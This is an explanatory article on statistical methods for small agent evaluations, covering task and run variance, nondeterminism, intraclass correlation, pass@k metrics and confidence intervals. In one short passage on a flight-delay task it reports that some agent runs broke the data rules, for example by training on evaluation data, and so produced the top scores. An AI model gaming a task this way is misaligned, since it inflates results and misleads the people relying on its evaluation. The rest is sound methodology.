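# Statistical methods for small, noisy evaluations of AI agents

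## What a small agent evaluation can measure

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a set of practical tasks and a grader, usually a program, records which ones it completes. The system is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces text. Software called the scaffold (many authors write "harness") gives the model prompts and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds back the result of each action, repeating the loop until the agent finishes or time runs out. An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, a definition also used in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The definition includes the scaffold because it can affect the score. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 research problems from chemistry, physics and other sciences, the model HY4 scored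 38.3 out of 100 in one scaffold and 27.3 in another.

A task is one problem with a stated goal and a rule for deciding whether the agent reached it. In an example from Anthropic, the agent has to fix a login page that accepts empty passwords, and automatic tests check the fix. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and a full pass is one run of every task in the benchmark. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently because the model's output is partly random and an early mistake in a long task affects later steps. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

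### Why agent evaluations are small

Question-and-answer benchmarks for language models can hold thousands of items, but agent benchmarks are usually far smaller. Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work, has fewer than 100 tasks (Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

Agent evaluations are often small partly because tasks take so much work to write. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a new long task needs a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader that can give partial credit. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites a figure of more than 40 hours of maintainers' work per task for FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks written by people. Automation reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. For *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a language model wrote, repaired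 and checked the tasks, and each accepted task still cost $35 to $40 and took an hour or two. The team stopped at 40 tasks and, in its main experiments, ran each model once on each task.

Running the agents also takes time and money, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks, more runs per task and more agents. Time limits in *DeltaScience* range from one hour to 48 hours per run, with a median of eight. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark has 77 tasks, stopped every run after three hours to contain the cost. The experiments in *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, cost about $93,000 for three agents, with a single run of each task per setting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026)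 estimates that running that programme eight times, enough to see how consistent the agents are, would cost roughly $320,000.

Anthropic calls 20 to 50 tasks a great start for a team building an agent, reasoning that early changes to a system have large effects, which small samples can detect. Detecting smaller differences between mature agents takes more tasks. Wang discusses another defence of tiny benchmarks, that agent tasks are too hard to solve by luck. This justifies accepting a single result when a model first solves an important open problem. Once several agents solve some of the tasks some of the time, though, comparisons between them have to meet the usual statistical standards.

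### A table of agents, tasks and runs

The results of an evaluation form a table with three dimensions: agents, tasks and runs. *DeltaScience* has 11 agents, 65 tasks and five runs of each agent on each task, which makes 3,575 results. The table below shows an invented example that is small enough to check by hand, with two agents, ten tasks and five runs. Each cell gives the number of successes out of five.

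| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| A's lead (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 |

In fourteen of the twenty cells, the agent succeeded in every run or failed in every run. Real agents often produce this pattern. In *DeltaScience*, 61.1% of the cells had no success in five runs and 13.8% had five successes. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra got full marks in every run on 42 of 50 computer-use tasks and in no run on six. The totals of 66% and 46% don't show this pattern. They also don't show that 16 of the 20 points in A's lead come from just two tasks, 5 and 6.

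### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The claim that agent A is better than agent B can refer to these ten tasks or to tasks of this sort. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February. Benchmark accuracy is an agent's expected success rate on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected success rate on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark is supposed to sample. The plain average, 66% for agent A, estimates both, but the uncertainty of the estimate differs between them. The report offers generalized linear mixed models for calculating the uncertainty in generalized accuracy.

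NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the publication, notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A thought experiment from Wang shows why. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, either score could easily have been five higher or lower, so a gap of two is weak evidence that the second model is better on questions outside the original list.

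Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the goal is to do well on the benchmark tasks themselves. Wang mentions a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important open problems as examples. The same applies to a company that wants to automate ten fixed monthly jobs, but not to one choosing an agent to fix next year's bugs, because those bugs are not in the benchmark.

Generalized accuracy also has a weakness, because it refers to a population of tasks that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Benchmark authors choose tasks because they are interesting, gradable or at hand, not by random sampling. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and that the assumptions behind it usually go unstated. Random sampling of tasks is one such assumption.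 Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, adopt it but warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. An interval for generalized accuracy is best read as a claim about other tasks that the same benchmark authors might equally well have written. This claim is modest, but it is closer to what most leaderboard readers want to know than a claim about ten particular problems.

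### The variance of an average score

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much a quantity scatters. Miller splits the variance of a language model's average score into a part from the questions and a part from the answers, and Milletarì and Kundu derive the same split for agents with repeated runs. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the agent runs m times on each.

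If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, a single run scores 1 or 0 with variance p(1 − p). This variance is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Averaging m independent runs per task divides the variance by m, and averaging over N tasks further divides it by N. Randomness in the runs therefore contributes σ²/(N·m) to the variance of the final score, where σ², the run variance, is p(1 − p) averaged over the tasks.

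Now suppose that the evaluator somehow knew the true success rate on every task. The average over the benchmark would still depend on which N tasks had found their way into it. Let τ² be the task variance, the variance of the true success rates across the population. The average of N independent draws from that population has variance τ²/N. By the law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability, the two contributions add up:

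Var(average score) = τ²/N + σ²/(N·m)

This variance applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks stay the same in every imagined repetition, so their true success rates are constants and τ²/N drops out, leaving only σ²/(N·m).

More runs per task therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. For generalized accuracy, further runs soon add little. Miller gives an example where true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Going from one run per task to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going from one to four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding tasks shrinks both the τ² and σ² terms of the variance.

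The interval for an agent's score can be much wider when the tasks are treated as a sample than when they are held fixed. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested one agent on 26 engineering tasks with three runs each, and the 95% interval for its score with the tasks held fixed is 0.305 to 0.326, about two points wide on a 100-point scale. *DeltaScience* has more than twice as many tasks and more runs per task, but it treats its tasks as a sample, and the interval for its best agent, which scored 61.3, is 51.3 to 70.6, about 19 points wide. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but *DeltaScience* describes its interval as far broader than the run-to-run noise on its fixed set of tasks.

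### How sure is the 20-point gap?

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the evaluation, which is the square root of the variance above. It depends on whether only the runs change between repetitions or the tasks change too.

Both agents faced the same tasks, so the natural procedure is a paired comparison, in which the evaluator subtracts the other agent's score from A's on each task and analyzes the differences. This cancels out the effect of tasks being hard for both agents. Miller recommends this whenever two models are tested on the same benchmark.

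For these ten tasks, each cell contributes its own run variance, which the evaluator estimates as r(1 − r)/(m − 1), where r is the observed success rate in the cell. The divisor is m − 1 rather than m because r is itself an estimate. Agent A has two cells at 4 out of 5, which contribute 0.04 each. Agent B has three cells at 1 or 4 out of 5, which contribute 0.04 each, and one at 2 out of 5, which contributes 0.06. The other cells contribute nothing. The sum is 0.26, and dividing by N² = 100 gives a variance of 0.0026. Its square root, 0.051, is the standard error.

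For *tasks like these*, the standard error comes from how A's lead varies across the ten tasks. The leads, as fractions, are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.2. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 1.12. Dividing by N − 1 = 9 gives the variance of a single lead, and dividing that by N = 10 gives the variance of the mean, whose square root, 0.112, is the standard error. It needs no separate term for random variation between runs, because the observed leads already include it.

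Many analysts would ignore the tasks and treat each agent's 50 runs as independent, with the same chance of success on every run. The variance of the difference between A and B is then 0.66 × 0.34/50 + 0.46 × 0.54/50, which gives a standard error of 0.097.

| Standard error | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks held fixed | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Ten tasks as a sample | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.112 |
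| 50 independent runs | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.097 |

A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The simplest method is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives an interval of 10 to 30 points for A's lead on these ten tasks, so A is clearly better on them. For tasks like these in general, the interval is −2 to 42 points, which leaves open whether A is better. Ten tasks are too few for the multiplier 1.96, which rests on an approximation that Wang applies to evaluations with more than 100 questions. The usual correction replaces it with 2.26, which widens the second interval to −5 to 45 points.

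The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good. It is not the probability that the agents are equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With the simple multiplier, the p-value for A's lead is about 0.0001 for the ten tasks themselves and about 0.07 for tasks like them.

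Treating the runs as independent coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would pass as significant, but this calculation is correct only when every task is equally hard for the agent, and the table rules that out. The calculation combines task variance with run variance and divides both by N·m. Task variance should be left out if the tasks are fixed, and divided by N alone if they are a sample, because running the same task five times does not add tasks to the sample. For a single agent, the resulting standard error falls between the two correct ones, as the columns for A and B show. For a gap between agents, the calculation also ignores the pairing, so its standard error happens to fall between 0.051 and 0.112 here but need not fall between the correct values in other data sets.

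Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent understates the standard error, and does so more as the number of runs grows. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 0.073 when they grouped the runs by task and 0.025 when they pooled all 400. Adding runs kept shrinking the pooled standard error, although the simulation still had only 20 tasks.

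Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Agent A's pooled interval, 66% plus or minus 13 points, has only about 63% coverage for generalized accuracy if 0.146 is the right standard error.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Suppose A's true lead on the wider population is 20 points. An evaluation like this one, with a standard error of 0.112, would produce a significant result only about 43% of the time, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence against A. To raise the power, an evaluator could double the runs to ten per task, which would lower the standard error to about 0.106. Using the same total number of runs on twenty tasks, with five runs each, would lower it to about 0.079 and raise the power to roughly 72%. With unlimited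 runs on the original ten tasks, the standard error would still be about 0.099. These projections assume that the variances estimated from ten tasks are accurate, and the true ones could be quite different.

Fourteen cells added nothing to the standard error of 0.051 for the fixed tasks, because the agent succeeded in all five runs or in none. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, such a cell has an estimated standard error of zero, but that does not establish that the true success rate is exactly 0 or 1. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will score five out of five in 59% of evaluations. The variance estimate is right on average over many evaluations, since cells with mixed results push it too high, but with so many all-or-nothing cells in one small table, 0.051 is more likely too small than too large. If the true rate in all fourteen were 95% or 5% instead of 100% or 0%, the standard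 error would be about 0.063. A's lead on the ten tasks would still be more than three times that.

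## How much results change from run to run

When the same agent repeats a benchmark, its score usually changes. In the invented example, the score of a single full pass has a standard deviation of about 6 points for agent A and between 9 and 10 points for agent B. This variation has several causes, and an evaluator can remove only some of them.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking for clarification and a 2% chance of denying the request. A setting called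 temperature controls how strongly the decoder favours the most likely token. In this example, halving the temperature raises the chance of looking up the order from 64% to 87%, and doubling it instead lowers the chance to 45%. At temperature 0 the decoder always picks the most likely token.

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but outputs can still differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests a server processes together. Hydari and Iqbal report a finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers often group requests from different users, so the rounding errors vary with traffic.

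These errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% on one computer configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. They tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9 points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

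A team that runs its own model can make the calculations repeatable, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Customers of a hosted model usually do not have this option. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often the agent succeeds has to let the runs differ anyway, because five identical runs contain no more information than one.

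The environment also makes results vary. Web pages change, online services fail and programs run out of memory or time. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes eight tasks with such tight limits on processors, memory or time that even the reference solutions did not finish consistently. Terminal-Bench 4.0 raised the time limit to eight hours on every task and repaired 19 tasks, and it reports fewer timeouts and errors as a result.

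Evaluators also have to decide how to count the remaining failures. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, scored every timeout as a wrong answer, with a 120-second limit. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, excluded runs that ended because credit ran out or the test environment crashed. Counting such failures measures the whole system as a user would experience it, while excluding them comes closer to measuring the agent alone.

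Finally, graders make mistakes. Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's own grading program on saved outputs and found that it gave zero to some recorded passes. Language models used as judges can also give different verdicts on the same output. In *AgentLens* (2026), however, the formal check of whether the agent had completed the task accounted for more of the variance in the quality index (60.5%) than the judges' scores did. Grading the same saved outputs several times measures the grader's noise without rerunning the agent.

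A grader that makes the same mistake every time adds no run-to-run variance. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different database language. An agent that followed the instructions could fail every time, and its consistent results would make the measurement look precise.

### How one token changes a run

An agent acts on the text it writes, so one different token can change a command, its output and everything the model reads afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this through two runs of a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent had to modify Django, a web framework, so that a program could loop directly over the pages in a Paginator object. It used Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.

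The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task. Two runs are not enough to prove that token 94 alone decided the outcome, since later steps could vary too, but they show how a small difference in wording can lead to a different strategy.

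Runs usually diverge early. With the model DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5, about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, the median was token 56, still early in a run of thousands of tokens.

### Sixty thousand runs on 500 tasks

To measure the effect on scores, Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the model's recommended setting and 0. They made ten passes over 500 tasks in each of the 12 settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation between passes, both in percentage points.

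| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

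The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. That gap tends to widen as an evaluator adds passes, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. A developer who runs an old and a new agent once each and finds a gain of 2 points therefore has little evidence that the new one is better.

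Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six rows. It also changed the agent being tested, as DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many full passes each agent needs before a comparison has 80% power at the 5% significance level. If SD is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between the agents, the number is

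n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (SD/Δ)²

The next table gives their results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations. The last column is calculated with the same formula for a benchmark of 20 similar tasks.

| True difference | 500 tasks, SD 0.7 | 500 tasks, SD 1.5 | 500 tasks, SD 1.8 | 20 tasks, SD 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 883 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 221 |
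| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Cutting a benchmark from 500 tasks to 20 multiplies the variance between passes by 25, which raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to 7.5 points. With nine passes, an evaluator can detect a difference of 2 points on the large benchmark, but the difference must be at least 10 points on the small one. The smallest pass counts in the table are too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known and an evaluator cannot estimate it from a single pass.

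These counts are for benchmark accuracy and leave out task variance. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the published mean and standard deviation imply that run variance and task variance are about equal, at 0.11 each. With 500 tasks, task variance alone gives generalized accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### Borderline tasks produce the noise

Newer agents also vary from pass to pass, but how much depends on how many tasks they solve only some of the time. *AgentLens* ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. It solved 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra rarely had mixed results, and its average score was 91.6% in four of its five passes and 87.6% in the other.

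An agent's score has little room to vary when it is close to the maximum. *VISTA* (2026) ran its agent three times on each of several benchmarks and found a standard deviation of 0.17 points on one where it averaged 99%. On two others, where it averaged 63%, the standard deviations were 2.4 and 3.0 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

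Results on individual tasks vary far more than the benchmark average. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making software faster, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average. The standard deviation of its score on the whole benchmark was only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancelled out. The same agents came first, second and last in all three passes, and only close competitors in the middle of the ranking changed places, so a single pass can be enough to separate agents whose scores are far apart.

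### One task, hundreds of runs

A company that wants an agent for one job cannot average over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied this situation with 584 runs of one task. The agent receives a program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and edits the program to improve the predictions. The score is the AUC, the probability that the resulting model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the original program scored 0.715. The evaluators calculated every score on a million flights the agent never saw.

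In their main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The highest and lowest average scores among the agents differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single agent, 0.0107. Scoring noise was only about 0.0005, so nearly all the variation between runs came from what the agents did. When two agents with the same model were compared by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

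They then replaced the model GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in all three scaffolds. The average gain was 0.0091, with a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115, so the upgrade clearly helped. If they had run each model only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time. Their formula for the number of runs, 16 × (SD/gap)², is the one above with 15.7 rounded up. It gives about 21 runs with each model to detect the upgrade. To distinguish two scaffolds running the same model, it gives 39 runs of each with GLM-5.3 and 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash. Both counts are for the widest gap observed between scaffolds, so agents with closer scores would need more runs.

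A few unusual runs can cause much of the measured variation. In the main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding all ten lowered the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. Reading the most extreme runs before calculating any statistics is therefore worthwhile.

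The results also depend on the test data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the gain from the larger model fell to 0.0027, which would take about 82 runs with each model to detect.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) summarizes how much of the variation in single results comes from the tasks and how much from chance:

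ICC = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

τ² is the task variance and σ² is the run variance. The ICC is 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task.

Agent B's ten success rates have a variance of 0.196, and its run variance, averaged over the tasks, is 0.09. Each rate comes from only five runs, so run-to-run variation adds 0.09/5 = 0.018 to the variance of the rates. Subtracting that leaves a task variance of 0.178, so the ICC is 0.178/(0.178 + 0.09) = 0.66. For agent A, the same calculation gives 0.84.

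The ICC also converts repeated runs into an equivalent number of tasks for estimating generalized accuracy. Running one task m times gives as much information as running m/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC) different tasks once each. For agent B, five runs of a task are equivalent to 1.4 tasks run once, so its 50 runs give about as much information as single runs on 14 different tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agent evaluations. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tool use, while FRAMES questions require combining information from several documents. Each model answered each question 64 times. The run variances in the table follow from their published ICCs and task variances.

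| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o run variance | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

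On GAIA level 3, GPT-5's run variance was more than double GPT-4o's, even though Mustahsan and colleagues read its higher ICC as a sign that it is more consistent there. GPT-4o failed almost every level 3 question, so its task variance was tiny and even a little randomness made up most of the total variance. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others rarely, which raised its task variance and therefore its ICC.

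They also advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. This rule would exclude some obvious improvements. Suppose an old agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while a new one solves each task 90% of the time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0. The run variance, which they also recommend reporting, is a better guide to consistency.

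Their estimates also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, and they recommend at least 32 runs for such difficult tasks. But their formula, unlike the calculation for agent B, does not subtract the run noise left in the observed success rates. That omission alone would produce a fall of about this size, so an evaluator who subtracts this noise needs fewer runs to avoid the bias. The estimate would still be imprecise, because level 3 has only 26 questions.

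### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Average accuracy doesn't show what happens when a user can try again, or when the agent has to work every time. Two metrics address these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has c successes in m runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

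pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Agent B solved task 7 in two of five runs. The five runs form C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. Three pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. Only one pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 10%. With k = 1, both metrics equal the ordinary success rate, 40%.

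Sediqin and colleagues estimate pass^k more simply, by raising the observed success rate to the power k. Here that would give 0.4² = 16% instead of 10%. On average, this estimate is too high when k is 2 or more, and the error is largest when there are few runs per task.

For the two agents in the invented example, the choice of metric changes the comparison:

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
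| Single attempt | 66% | 46% |
| pass@2 | 70% | 55% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 70% |
| pass^2 | 62% | 37% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 30% |

Each agent solved seven of the ten tasks at least once, so A's lead disappears in pass@5. The two agents did equally well for a user who can make five attempts and recognize a correct result. A was still 20 points ahead in pass^5, which matters to a user who needs an agent to succeed five times in a row. With only five runs, each task contributes a single yes or no to each measure, so an evaluator who cares about five attempts should run each task more than five times.

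Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with rates of 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% respectively. For GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun*, four more attempts raised the success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%, because the agent failed the same tasks almost every time.

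Pass@k describes what a user can obtain only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. In the flight-delay task, the agent had labelled data for comparing its programs, and keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as upgrading to the larger model did. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected the attempts that broke the rules. Without that check, choosing the highest score would have favoured those attempts.

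## Interval formulas for one agent's success rate

Agent A failed task 8 of the invented example in all five runs, but its true success rate on that task could still be well above zero. An interval formula turns a count such as 0 out of 5 into a range of plausible success rates. Several formulas are common, and their ranges differ most when there are few results.

The formulas below assume that n results are independent and share one true success rate, p. Five runs of one agent on one task meet these assumptions. So do single runs on n tasks drawn at random from a large population, in which case p is the agent's generalized accuracy. The number of successes is s, the observed success rate is p̂ = s/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

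### The central-limit interval

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The usual interval, which statisticians also call the Wald interval, takes this approximation at face value:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 0 successes in 5 runs, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though five failures do not prove that the agent can never succeed. For 4 successes in 5 runs, the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.15, although a success rate cannot exceed 1.

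*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results. One example is a 20-question LangChain benchmark in which an agent spells out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter. With 20 questions, the interval's upper limit exceeds 1 whenever the agent fails one, two or three of them, and the interval has zero width when it fails none.

### Three alternatives

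The central-limit formula calculates the scatter from the observed success rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval instead tests each candidate value of p with the scatter that this value would produce. It keeps every p for which the distance between p̂ and p is at most z × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits:

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

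The centre of this interval is a weighted average of p̂ and 0.5. It is the success rate the agent would have after adding z² (about four) imaginary results, half of them successes, as Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. For 0 successes out of 5, the centre is 0.22 and the interval is 0 to 0.43. The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies this by adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the central-limit formula.

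The Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit, p_L, is the success rate at which s or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit, p_U, is the rate at which s or fewer successes would have that probability:

Σ C(n, k) × p_L^k × (1 − p_L)^(n − k) = 0.025, summed over k from s to n

Σ C(n, k) × p_U^k × (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = 0.025, summed over k from 0 to s

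The lower limit is 0 when the agent never succeeds, and the upper limit is 1 when it always does. For 0 successes out of 5, the second equation reduces to (1 − p_U)^5 = 0.025, so p_U is 0.52. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible p, but its coverage is often higher than 95% and its interval wider than necessary.

The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about p before seeing the results. A uniform prior treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Multiplying it by the probability of the observed results gives the posterior, the distribution of p in the light of the data, which in this case has a simple form:

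p ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

With a uniform prior, the posterior for the success rate is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. A 95% credible interval cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end. For 0 out of 5, the posterior is Beta(1, 6) and the interval is about 0.004 to 0.46. The Clopper-Pearson limits also come from beta distributions, but the lower limit leaves out the added success and the upper limit leaves out the added failure, which makes the interval wider.

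| Interval | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 33 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-limit | 0 to 0 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.51 to 0.79 |
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.004 to 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

With 50 independent results, the choice of formula hardly matters. But the last column pools agent A's runs across tasks, so all four of its intervals are too narrow for generalized accuracy.

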